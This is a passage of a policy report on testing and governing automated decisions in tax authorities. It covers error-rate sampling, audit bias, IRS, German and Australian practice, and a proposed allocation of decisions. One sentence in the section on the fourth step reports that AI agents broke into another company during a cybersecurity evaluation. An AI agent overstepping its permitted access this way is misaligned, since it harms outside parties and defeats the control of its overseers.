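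Closed files are also more complete and accurate than live ones. By the time an official closes a claim, missing receipts have arrived and errors such as a wrong employer's name have been corrected. The second step tests the software on claims as they come in. Officials must not see its output yet, or the comparison will partly measure how readily they agree with it.

The third step is necessary because an accurate system can still fail to improve results. The International Growth Centre describes research in Senegal in which officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm had selected it. Audits chosen by inspectors also uncovered more evasion. In an Indian state, machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms", which sell false invoices, but collections did not significantly increase. The models' predictions didn't quite match a violation the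 authority could prove, and the audit teams lacked the capacity to follow up. A test on closed cases could have missed these problems. In Paraguay, by contrast, results suggest that a customs algorithm raises the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73%, with about 70% fewer full inspections.

Many systems should stay at the third step permanently, whatever their error rate. These are the systems used for grade 4 decisions and for decisions that need an official's opinion.

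At the fourth step the software becomes the decision-maker, so the legal power, the accountable owner and the appeal route must already be in place. The authority should also use technical permissions to cap how many claims the software may decide in a day and how much it may pay out. Instructions alone are a weak limit. For example, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation that the research organisation METR later investigated. If the payment system rejects any payment above £500 from the software's account, the limit holds even if the software misinterprets it.

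Sending the software back also requires people who can take over. If the software decides 400,000 claims a year and an official needs 15 minutes per claim, the authority would need more than 60 full-time officials to replace it. An authority that has already let those officials go can't really return to the third step, so it should keep some of them or be ready to let claims wait.

Widening the use of an AI tool is the easiest change to make without noticing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes a tool the IRS developed to help select returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to select returns for audits based on the risk of non-compliance, but the IRS listed all three uses as one. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS would assess the risks and benefits of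 each use. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, because a tool that works well for a study may work badly on a different group of taxpayers, and anyone it wrongly selects for enforcement comes under suspicion.

In June 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's independent watchdog, found a similar problem with live chat and a chatbot for people with unpaid tax or overdue returns. MeriTalk reports that the IRS had expanded these services without reliable measures of how well they worked.

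### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the software makes no errors in n independently checked cases. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a system that is occasionally wrong can have a lucky run. The chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small error rates ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

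p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 error-free cases, the authority can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. It needs about 3,000 error-free cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%, but only 60 to show that it is below 5%, which is roughly the referral threshold for the £2,000 decisions in the earlier example.

If the sample contains errors, the authority needs a larger one to support the same limit. It also has to decide in advance how many cases to check and how many errors to allow. The last column of the table shows how likely a system is to pass if its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit.

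| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 32% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The error-free test needs the smallest sample, but nearly four out of five systems with half the permitted error rate would fail it. An authority that expects a few errors should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start.

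After a failed test, the corrected software needs to be tested on new cases. If it passes the same 3,000 cases, that is little evidence about how it handles cases nobody has checked. Even with new cases, repeated attempts weaken the test. A system with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. If developers submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

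The error rate can also be high for a small group even when it is low overall. If 2% of claimants recently moved from abroad, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Even with no errors among those 60, the upper limit on that group's error rate is 5%, fifty times the overall limit. The authority has to check more of the group's claims or send those claims to officials.

The 3/n rule also assumes that errors occur independently, so a test can miss a rare shared error. Suppose a flaw affects one claim in 10,000, such as those from people who changed both employer and surname in the same month. A sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of these claims. If the authority then handles 10 million claims, the flaw produces 1,000 wrong decisions. Other flaws appear only after the test. The software can get all 3,000 cases right in February and still get every claim wrong in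 April, when a new allowance takes effect.

Testing more random cases helps with the first kind of flaw but not the second. The authority also needs to test invented cases that combine unusual facts, and to limit how many decisions the software can issue before somebody checks a sample.

### Returns that nobody audits

These calculations assume that the authority can find out the right answer for any case it chooses to check. With tax evasion, it usually knows the answer only for returns it has audited, which it chose because they looked suspicious. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

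Suppose a tax authority audited builders mainly after tip-offs and found errors in 40% of the returns it checked. It also audited a few online sellers, with little reason to suspect them, and found errors in 10%. A model trained on these audits would rate builders' returns as four times as likely to contain errors, even if the two trades are equally honest overall. The authority would then audit more builders, and online sellers could start cheating without it showing up in the audit data.

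Random audits help estimate how many wrong returns a risk model misses, which auditing only high-risk returns can't do. Suppose an authority receives a million returns and audits the 5,000 with the highest risk scores, of which 3,000, or 60%, turn out to be wrong. It then audits 300 of the remaining 995,000 at random and finds 12 wrong, or 4%. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 2% and 7%, so the model has missed between about 20,000 and 70,000 wrong returns. The random audits also show which kinds of return the model tends to miss, and give developers some training data that doesn't depend on which returns looked suspicious in the past.

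The burden of random audits falls partly on the 288 people who have to produce their records although they did nothing wrong. Auditors also miss some evasion, so even a random audit understates it. If the tax authority records an error whenever a taxpayer fails to reply, some of the returns it counts as wrong will belong to people who had moved house. It should record unanswered letters separately from errors that an auditor confirmed.

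Another approach to the problem is to train AI models on current tax returns instead of past audit results. According to Accounting Today, the IRS did this when it revamped how it selects returns. This should make the models less likely to keep selecting the kinds of returns that looked suspicious in the past, but a model trained only on returns can't learn which of them were wrong. TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine the models. That is sensible, but the results need to include random audits. Otherwise, they will mostly show how the models perform on returns that already looked suspicious.

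### Racial disparity in US audit selection

A system can treat groups differently even if it never receives information about who belongs to them. Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers about their race, so the researchers used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

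Such guesses are often wrong for individuals, so the researchers compared audit rates in two ways. One method weighted each taxpayer by the estimated probability, and the other measured how audit rates rose with that probability. Under certain conditions, which the researchers could check against voter records that list race, the first method understates the disparity and the second overstates it, so the true figure should lie between the two.

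"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the difference came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others.

A difference in audit rates doesn't prove unfairness, because errors might be more common in one group. To check this, the researchers used the IRS's random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which credit claimants to audit. They found that selecting the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The disparity tended to grow when the selection aimed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax, even though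 neither aim mentions race.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, and would test changes to how it selected them. The IRS's progress since then is less clear. In April 2024 GAO published a report on fairness in selecting these audits. GAO says that by December 2025 the IRS had implemented two of the 16 recommendations made in that report and two other reports on tax enforcement and estimates.

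The data are more than a decade old, so the ratio may have changed. The method is still useful to an authority that lacks data on a characteristic it needs to test for. If the law on sensitive data allows, the authority can estimate the characteristic for the test alone, publish only group totals and keep the estimates away from anyone who selects cases. It should do this at the second step, before the software affects anybody.

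### Testing at the IRS since 2025

The IRS has had to introduce AI while losing many of the people who could test it. GAO counted 126 AI uses at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of the 126, 77 were still in development. Part of the increase came from late reporting, since 43 of the uses began before August 2022 but were added to the list later. The list has kept growing, and ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports 225 uses in December 2025.

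Most of the fraud and compliance tools produce a score or a recommendation for an official. GAO found two that decide without human review. One determines whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged for a risk of identity theft. The other pauses a refund if the return may involve identity theft, and an employee then decides whether to release it.

The IRS workforce shrank by 25%, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The agency's chief information officer said it had lost about 40% of its IT staff and 80% of its executives in a year, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports a fall of only 16% in the IT job classification, based on a TIGTA memo. The 40% and 16% figures may count different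 groups, since people can leave the IT department and keep their job classification. Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) reports that the IRS has since made more than 4,000 hires, but its total headcount has barely changed.

GAO reports that, in the cuts, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 people who worked on AI, and the team overseeing AI lost over three-quarters of its staff. That team stopped its quality reviews of the AI inventory in early 2025. GAO then found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the listed uses had no stated benefit, which makes it hard to decide whether a pilot has succeeded. The inventory also left out several tools that help build criminal cases. The IRS had not identified which AI skills it needed or made a plan to fill the gaps. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

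In September 2026 TIGTA looked at five AI uses that help the IRS choose its workload. All five were already in operation, and the IRS classed them as high-impact. ExecutiveGov reports that two had no documented impact assessment, and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance the White House budget office had since replaced. Four had no records of data quality testing. The models drew on a data warehouse whose internal web page includes advice not to rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

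IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have, since missing records don't prove that nobody ran a test. But FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* quotes TIGTA's finding that managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" these checks. This is a serious weakness after so many departures, because if the person who tested a model has left without keeping a record, her successor can't repeat the test after the next update or tell whether the results have become worse.

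The IRS said it had introduced standard data checks in July and would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. There seems to be no public confirmation that it has finished the assessments.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the software, under one set of rules, with one kind of data. If any of these changes, the tax authority should test again rather than rely on the old error rate.

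A change in the law is the hardest to deal with, because no closed cases exist under the new rules. Officials have to write test cases and then decide the first live claims while the software runs alongside them. The wait is longer for audit selection, because the tax authority first has to complete some audits. IRS officials told GAO that having fewer enforcement staff means fewer audits, so the agency may not have enough data to retrain its models when new tax laws change how people behave.

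A new version of the model is easier to test. The authority can run both versions on the same 3,000 claims and have officials examine every claim where the results differ. If there are 40 such claims, this takes a day or two. If the authority rents a language model, the contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates, because otherwise the model can change without the authority knowing.

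Changes in the data are the easiest to miss. For example, an employer may start reporting monthly pay in a field that used to hold weekly pay, or a new online form may lead people to leave a box empty. Taxpayers may also learn that the software approves claims under £500 without receipts, and claims just below that limit will soon become common. A daily count of approvals, refusals and referrals can reveal such changes early. If any of these counts jumps suddenly, automatic decisions should pause until an official has found the cause.

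The AI policy that the IRS (2026) adopted in February presumes that any AI that influences who gets audited is high-impact. High-impact AI needs testing before deployment, an impact assessment with a schedule for reassessment, and continuous monitoring. Project teams must also update their records when they retrain a model, add new data or change its purpose. But the policy's list of these changes doesn't itself require a new test, so a team could satisfy it by updating the model's date and description without checking the model again.

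Random checks should continue even when nothing appears to have changed. If an authority checks 250 automatic decisions a month and finds no errors in a year, those 3,000 checks are enough to confirm an error rate below 0.1%. If a fault then raises the rate to 2%, the checks should find about five errors in the first month.

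## A worked allocation for a tax authority

Germany already assesses part of its income tax in the automatic with referral mode. Section 155(4) of its Fiscal Code lets tax offices issue an assessment entirely by software unless something about the case calls for an official. Section 88(5) lets them use a risk filter to find the returns that need a person, on four conditions:

- The filter must send enough randomly chosen cases to officials for a full check.
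- Officials must examine the cases that the filter picks out.
- Officials must be able to pull any other case for a full check.
- The authority must regularly test whether the filter still works.

### The route of a German tax return

A typical employee files her return online. Her employer and insurers have already sent their figures to the tax office, and software compares them with hers. The filter then applies its conditions. Outsiders know little about these conditions because the Code forbids publishing details that could help people get round them. If nothing stands out, software calculates the tax and issues the assessment. Otherwise the return goes to an official, who decides what to accept and whether to ask for evidence.

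The taxpayer can also bring in an official. The return has a field for anything the ordinary boxes can't express, and if she writes in it, under the Code that is a reason for an official to handle the case. She can therefore explain unusual circumstances before the assessment, whereas in most systems she would have to wait for the wrong bill and then object.

The share of income tax assessments that software handles alone is still fairly small. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025) contains the national figures the federal government gave parliament, and the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025) contains those from Berlin's finance department.

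| Year | Germany | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 25.3% |

Taxpayers filed 81.1% of income tax returns electronically in 2024, and officials must have handled roughly four out of five of those, so paper returns aren't the main reason so few are processed automatically. The mix of taxpayers probably matters more. Among Berlin's local offices, the share processed automatically ranged from 19.8% in Zehlendorf, a wealthy district where more people presumably have rents and investments to declare, to 32.9% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf. At the office for international cases it was 0.3%.

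New laws also add manual work. Berlin's finance department lists more than 20 since 2016 that did so, at least for a time, including relief for energy-saving renovations and a tax exemption for solar panels. The department doesn't measure how much any of them reduced the share of cases handled automatically.

A member of Berlin's parliament quotes a remark by Germany's federal auditors that the federal and state governments had spent 16 years on KONSENS, a "megaproject" to give all 16 states the same tax software. The remark is about the software's progress, not whether the automatic assessments are right. Berlin has not yet installed a KONSENS tool for analysing the share of cases it assesses automatically, and the finance department blames a lack of staff and more urgent work. Without such a tool, a state can count its automatic cases but will find it harder to explain why the number changes.

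North Rhine-Westphalia has added a machine-learning system to the filter. According to PwC Deutschland's *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025), which summarises the state's announcement, the pilot was to start in May 2025 at four tax offices (Brühl, Bielefeld-Außenstadt, Hamm and Lübbecke). The AI module uses patterns in the tax data to identify straightforward returns that need little checking, and software then processes those returns automatically. The pilot began with employees' returns, including common extras such as investment income and household services, and the state already planned to extend it.

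The module changes who looks at a return, while written rules still calculate the tax. That makes it less risky than a model that sets the amount. But when the module clears a return, no official judges the case, so the module decides that the taxpayer's figures stand. Finland's law, which requires people to define the rules in advance, would probably not allow this. The announcement came before the pilot, so it can't show whether the module made assessments faster or missed more errors. The random checks under section 88(5) are the natural way to find out, if officials keep separate records of the returns the module cleared and those the older filter would have cleared anyway.

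### Ten decisions

The following table is this report's own proposal, and no tax authority has adopted it. It assumes a legal position roughly like the UK's, where a computer may apply written rules in an officer's place but no statute clearly authorises machine-learning systems to make decisions. The grades follow the procedure set out earlier and assume a taxpayer with a low income and no adviser.

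| Decision | Legal position | Discretion | Grade | Mode | What would change the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic in a return | Software may apply written rules | None | 1 | Automatic | An official decides if the correction depends on a belief about the facts |
| Charge a fixed late-filing penalty | Software may apply written rules | None | 1 | Automatic | An official looks at the case before further charges take the total above grade 1 |
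| Release a refund | Software may apply written rules | Little | 2 | Automatic with referral | Tighter conditions if random checks find more false claims |
| Hold a refund | May count as a solely automated decision | Some | 3 | Automatic with referral: software may hold for ten working days, and an official decides on anything longer | No automatic holds if officials keep missing the deadline |
| Select a return for audit | Usually allowed if an official then examines the return | Considerable | 3 | AI recommends | Human decides if the system singles out a group without good reason |
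| Estimate the tax when there is no return | Needs somebody's judgement | Considerable | 4 | AI recommends | Human decides if the estimate rests on averages |
| Reduce a penalty for disclosure | An officer must weigh the disclosure | High | 2 | Human decides | AI recommends if tests show that it makes officials more consistent and no less accurate |
| Agree a payment plan | The authority can set general terms | Some | 3 | Automatic with referral: software accepts standard plans | Tighter terms if people default on plans they couldn't afford |
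| Seize a bank balance | Statutory power with safeguards | High | 4 | Human decides | Nothing at present |
| Refer a case for prosecution | Criminal law and separate data rules | High | 4 | Human decides | Nothing at present |

Releasing a refund is grade 2 because of the risk of fraud. An estimated assessment is grade 4 under the rule on shared errors. The bill alone would be grade 3, since it might come to two or three months' income. But as with Robodebt, if the method is wrong, the authority can't tell from its own records whose bills are wrong, because those records lack the real figures.

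Polish Express' *Dostałeś automatyczną karę od HMRC za Self Assessment?*, which cites HMRC's accounts, gives some evidence for the penalty row. HMRC cancelled a record 48,189 penalties on appeal in 2025–26, when it issued about 8.1 million. That is 0.6% if both figures cover the same kinds of penalty. However, 65% of the people who appealed won, so there may be many more bad penalties that nobody challenges. Only 5,499 appeals succeeded in 2020–21, and HMRC says its online process has made people more likely to appeal. One common mistake is to penalise people who have left the country and no longer have to file. Fixed penalties can stay automatic, but HMRC should search its own records for obvious mistakes and cancel those penalties without waiting for an appeal.

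The table's rows on debt may soon matter more in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC makes progress on tackling tax debt* (2026) reports that taxpayers owed £43.8 billion at the end of 2025–26 and recommends making payment plans more automated. This fits the table's allocation, as long as an official deals with people who can't afford a standard plan. HMRC has also consulted on using its power to take money from bank accounts for smaller debts. A smaller debt doesn't automatically lower the decision's grade, because taking £600 from someone who lives on £250 a week can do more damage than taking £6,000 from someone with savings. The wider power would therefore need at least the same safeguards.

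### Holding a refund

For a parent who needs the refund to pay the rent, a long delay is grade 3, so an official would normally decide before anything happens. But if software flags a claim as suspicious at midnight and no official is free until Thursday, the decision to pay or hold the money until then has to be made without one. If the default is to pay, a fraudster can withdraw the money before an official reviews the claim.

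Suppose software flags 10,000 refunds that average £1,500, and 3,000 of them are false. Paying them all would cost the authority £4.5 million. Holding them all delays 7,000 honest people, and if each week costs an honest claimant £20 in borrowing and bank charges, together they lose £140,000 a week. A two-week hold costs them £280,000, which seems a fair price for preventing most of the fraud. A ten-week hold costs them £1.4 million, and if the files sit in a queue for the last eight weeks, the extra £1.12 million prevents no more fraud.

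So the software should be able to start a hold but not extend it. In the proposal, it may stop a payment for ten working days. If no official has reviewed the evidence and decided to continue the hold by then, the authority pays. On the first day, the claimant gets a message with the reason for the hold, the date by which an official must decide, and a phone number to call if they can't wait. If the authority has too few officials to meet the deadline, it must release payments without review, whereas an open-ended hold would leave taxpayers waiting.

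Criminals could exploit the deadline by filing 50,000 false claims in one week, more than officials can read in ten days. The accountable owner could then review the evidence for a defined batch, such as claims that use the same stolen payroll file, and extend the hold on that batch. The extension is still an automatic decision about each person in the batch, because nobody has read that person's claim. It needs its own legal basis, a new end date and a quick way for honest claimants to get released from the hold.

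### Selecting a return for audit

There is a decent case for letting software select audits by itself. Being selected doesn't change anybody's tax bill, and officials have prejudices of their own, as the Dutch childcare scandal showed. If officials can overrule a good ranking whenever they like, the authority may lose much of the ranking's benefit.

But an audit takes the taxpayer's time and may cost her an accountant's fee, and she can't get the time back if the audit finds nothing. That would make selection grade 2. The risk of a shared error raises it to 3, because a model that unfairly targets one group can do so for years, and audit records alone won't show whom it selected unfairly.

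Having an official review a case before opening it also takes little time compared with a full audit. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, German tax offices had about 12,360 full-time-equivalent business auditors and completed 147,168 audits in 2024, or roughly 12 per auditor. An hour of review per case would therefore take about 12 hours a year for each auditor, less than 1% of their working time. The argument is weaker for a letter that asks for one receipt, since the review could take longer than the audit.

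The official should check the returns that the system ranked high, not rank them again. For each one, she writes down the entry that raises a question, and drops the case if she can't find one. If she wants to add a return that the system ranked low, she also has to write down an entry that raises a question. A score of 0.93 doesn't count as a reason, and neither does the taxpayer's nationality or neighbourhood.

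The authority still has to test audit rates across whole groups for discrimination. In 2024, German auditors examined 29.6% of large businesses but only 0.7% of the smallest, so for most small firms the only decision is not to audit them, and no person makes it. The authority also has to audit some of these firms at random to find out what the system misses.

### Reducing a penalty for disclosure

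In the UK, a taxpayer who makes a careless error can owe a penalty of up to 30% of the tax at stake. The maximum is 70% if the error was deliberate and 100% if she also concealed it. An officer then reduces the percentage according to how well she told HMRC about the error, helped to work out the tax and gave access to her records.

Suppose the mistake was careless, involved £10,000 of tax, and came to light only after HMRC had started asking questions. The penalty must be between 15% and 30% of that tax. If the officer gives the taxpayer 80% of the available reduction, she takes 12 percentage points off the maximum, and the penalty is £1,800. At 60% of the reduction, it would be £2,100. If she had found the mistake deliberate, the range would be 35% to 70%, and the penalty with 80% of the reduction would be £4,200.

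The reduction is therefore worth a few hundred pounds in this case, while the finding about her state of mind is worth £2,400. These are separate decisions, and the table grades only the first. An official should make the second without a recommendation from the AI, because a suggested finding of "deliberate" is hard to ignore and hard to check.

For the reduction alone, the main argument for AI is consistency. Two officers may well give 60% and 80% for the same conduct, and a model trained on thousands of past cases could show each of them what her colleagues usually do. But Jeremy Hirschhorn, the second commissioner of the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), has said that AI "cannot determine what constitutes fairness and reasonableness" (quoted in Partis, 2025, *ATO ‘hypervigilant’ with oversight of AI activities, Hirschhorn assures practitioners*). He may be right, but a model could still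 predict well what experienced officials consider fair, and an authority can test whether it does.

The stronger objection is that the law requires a judgement about one person. Solicitors Journal's *Cox v HMRC* describes a case about a related power, the suspension of penalties, in which HMRC had applied internal criteria for the conditions it would set. The couple lost, but the tribunal stressed that HMRC must consider the particular taxpayer and the causes of that person's carelessness. An average of past reductions doesn't show why a taxpayer took three months to send her bank statements. If she was caring for her dying father, the delay shouldn't count against her, and the model's training data might not include a similar case.

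For now, the official should set the figure, and AI should only put the letters and phone calls in date order. The authority can run a small trial to find out whether a recommendation would help. It gives 100 closed files to two groups of officials, only one of which sees the model's figure, and asks a panel to decide the same files independently. If the officials who see the model's figure agree with one another more and are also closer to the panel, the authority can change the mode to "AI recommends". If they agree with one another more but are no closer to the panel, they may be copying the model.

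A legislature can also make such a decision mechanical. IBTimes UK's *One Tax Return Mistake Could Trigger Hefty HMRC Fines Under New Rules* describes draft UK legislation under which HMRC could send a notice asking a taxpayer to correct a suspected error or explain why it needs no correction. If she missed the deadline, the law would treat the error as deliberate. Software can check whether she missed it, but on £10,000 of tax, missing it would raise the maximum penalty from £3,000 to £7,000, and she may have missed it because she was in hospital. The rule would remove discretion without lowering the stakes, so an official should still review the case before HMRC charges the higher penalty.

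### Software that may grant but not refuse

Several rows follow the rule that software may give people what they ask for, but only an official may refuse. Finnish Customs works much like this. In its AI statement, a copy of which ANU Cybernetics has published, the ATO similarly promises that humans will always make the decisions that harm taxpayers' rights. The rule is attractive because a wrongly refused person may be ill or unable to argue, while a wrongly granted claim mostly costs the treasury money.

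Most of the fraud that comes with automatic payment isn't caused by the rule. Suppose software pays 940,000 claims automatically, and 0.5% of them are false, at an average of £400. The authority loses £1.88 million. Letting software refuse claims wouldn't save any of that money, because the software didn't flag those claims.

The rule costs money when the software suspects a claim and could have refused it immediately. For example, a tax authority might receive 10,000 such claims of £1,000 each. Each review costs £40, officials wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims and wrongly approve 3% of invalid ones, and wrongly refusing an honest person does £2,000 of harm.

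| Genuine claims among the 10,000 | Total cost if software refuses them all | Total cost if officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1,000,000 | £715,000 |
| 1% | £200,000 | £703,000 |

If 5% of the claims are genuine, the rule is worth having on cost alone. If only 1% are, it costs about £50 extra per claim, partly for the officials' time and partly because they let some false claims through. The costs in the two columns are equal when about 3.6% are genuine. An authority could reasonably pay the £50 to make sure that somebody reads an honest person's claim before refusing it, but it should be aware of the extra cost when it decides.

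A shortage of officials costs far more, so the authority can afford the rule only if it has enough of them to review the claims. If officials review only 6,000 of the 10,000 suspicious claims in time and the authority has to pay the other 4,000, then at the 5% rate it pays 3,800 false claims worth £3.8 million.

The authority can reduce the load by letting a claim lapse when the claimant doesn't reply. The software asks her to confirm her identity or send a document, and many fraudsters will never respond. Robodebt shows the danger of this approach, because it raised debts against people who had not replied. A lapsed claim should leave the person owing nothing and free to claim again until the normal time limit, and the authority should try a second way of reaching her before it closes the file. She may still lose a refund of her own money because the authority has an old address, so large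 claims should go to an official anyway.

Granting a request can also do harm. If software accepts a payment plan of £300 a month from someone who can spare only £100, she will default and end up worse off than if an official had talked to her first. If a refund is paid in error, the authority may demand it back two years later. The rule works best where granting the request clearly leaves the person better off and she can keep what she gets.

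The £100 late-filing penalty is an exception to the rule, since software imposes it without anyone's approval. The exception seems justified because the penalty is a grade 1 charge that depends on a date and is easy to cancel. An authority that prefers no exceptions can leave all penalties to officials, as Finnish Customs does, at the staffing cost calculated earlier.

### How many officials the filter needs

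Suppose an authority receives 1,000,000 returns a year, a review takes 30 minutes and an official has 1,500 hours a year for reviews.

| Share sent to officials | Cases | Hours | Full-time officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 30,000 | 20 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 67 |
| 83.3%, as in Germany in 2024 | 833,000 | 416,500 | 278 |

The German row borrows only the percentage. Many German returns probably take an official less than half an hour, and some take much longer.

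If officials also fully check a random 1% of returns, that adds 10,000 cases and takes between three and four more people. The annual average also understates how many people are needed just before the deadline, when returns arrive in a rush. If half of the 60,000 referred returns arrive in eight weeks, officials have to do 1,875 hours of work a week. At about 33 hours per person, that takes 57 people, nearly three times the annual average. An authority with only 20 reviewers needs temporary help in those weeks, or has to tell taxpayers in advance to expect a queue.

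Suppose the filter refers 20% of returns, but the authority has only 50 of the 67 officials it needs. They can handle 150,000 of the 200,000 cases a year. The authority can let the queue grow by 50,000 cases a year, which brings complaints, or cut each review to about 22 minutes, which brings mistakes. It can also loosen the filter so that only 150,000 returns reach an official.

Loosening the filter can cost more than it saves, but it is the most tempting option because hardly anyone notices. The queue disappears, and the rise in the automatic share from 80% to 85% looks like progress in an annual report. Suppose the software would get 6% of those 50,000 returns wrong, compared with 3% for officials. The extra 1,500 wrong decisions, at £2,000 each, would cost £3 million, while the reviews would have cost £2 million. The department would save the £2 million, but taxpayers and the treasury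 would bear the £3 million, so the manager who makes the change may never see the loss.

German tax offices could face this kind of pressure. They had about 6,870 unfilled posts in 2024, and section 88(5) requires them to take the economy of administration into account when they design the filter. None of the published figures shows that a state has loosened its filter because it lacked staff. But the filter's conditions are secret, so an outsider who saw the automatic share rise couldn't tell whether the software had improved or the filter had become weaker.

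An authority that is short of reviewers should use them where they prevent the most harm. The benefit of reviewing a case is roughly (p − h) × L, where p is the software's chance of error, h is the official's, and L is the loss from a mistake. If the software has a 4% chance of error and the official 3%, reviewing a £50,000 decision has a benefit of £500. If the software has a 20% chance of error and the official 3%, reviewing a £500 decision has a benefit of only £85, even though the software is far more likely to be wrong. Officials should start with the cases where review has the largest benefit and work down until the hours run out.

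The person who manages the queue shouldn't be able to change the filter. Any change should go to the accountable owner, with a note saying whether the reason is better accuracy or too few staff, and how many more wrong decisions to expect. The authority should also protect the hours for random checks, because they are the easiest to cut and without them nobody would find out what a looser filter had let through.

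### Bulk notices at the Australian Taxation Office

In November 2026 the ATO denied that AI makes compliance decisions or determines what taxpayers owe (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). The question came up because the ATO had issued more than 84,000 director penalty notices in the 2024–25 financial year. That was 136% more than in the previous year, according to the Tax Ombudsman's *Terms of reference* for a review of the notices.

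When an Australian company fails to pay certain taxes or its employees' superannuation (compulsory pension contributions) on time, its directors become personally liable. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) can then send a director a notice that states what she owes and what she can do about it. If she does none of those things within 21 days, the ATO can sue her. The law creates the debt, so the ATO could truthfully say that neither an AI nor an official had determined her obligation. But the notice changes her situation, because she now has three weeks to act or risk losing her house over her company's unpaid debts.

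Some of the notices have been wrong. A director generally owes nothing if an outside administrator had taken over the company before the tax fell due. *A resourcing shift in the ATO?* (Butler, O'Connell and Gamble, 2025) reports that the ATO's systems did not always check for this. In some cases the false debt stayed on the director's account for more than 12 months after the ATO first heard about it, and the ATO often put the director's personal tax refunds towards it. Butler and colleagues are lawyers who represent such directors, so they see the cases that went wrong and can't say how common they are. They had also started to see the ATO withdraw wrong notices and restore refunds. They suggest that automation may help explain both the errors and the lack of staff to correct them.

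The grading procedure gives the same answer whatever kind of software compiled the list. A director who takes home A$5,000 a month and receives a notice for A$40,000 stands to lose eight months' income, which scores 4 for loss. The time taken to fix a mistake scores at least 3. Who must act also scores at least 3, because she has to raise the defence herself, and the Tax Ombudsman has heard that former directors struggle to get information from the ATO once they are no longer the company's contact. Some people also became directors under pressure from an abusive partner and never controlled the company, and checking payment dates won't reveal that.

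A grade 4 decision needs an official, which is feasible here. At half an hour each, 84,000 notices would take 42,000 hours, or 28 full-time officials. Even at an hour each, they would take 56. Software could first compare the tax dates with the date on which an administrator took over and remove every case that fails this check. The official would then look for what the records don't show clearly, such as whether a director resigned years ago or had reported abuse. Officials at the ATO may already do this, as the number of notices doesn't rule it out. The Ombudsman is examining how the ATO selects cases, among other things, and her report should come out in April 2027.

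An authority that graded only its AI would have missed the notices. The ATO correctly explains that automated processes can run without AI, so an assurance about AI alone is less useful to a director. Australia's information regulator wants agencies to disclose every type of automated decision-making, "from simple calculators to machine learning", according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. The regulator found that only four of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions disclosed that they did so, and the ATO was one of the four.

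Gentler letters need a grade too. The ATO sent employers "nudge" letters about unpaid superannuation, and critics alleged that the data matching behind them had failed. Hirschhorn told a parliamentary committee that the office had used "what would be described as AI for decades" but kept it separate from data matching. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that the Treasurer then confirmed a pause on the letters. A letter that only asks an employer to check its records would be grade 1. If the figures might be wrong for thousands of employers, and the ATO can't tell which, the procedure raises the grade to 2. Officials should then check a sample before the next batch goes out.

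## AI in preparing returns and giving tax advice

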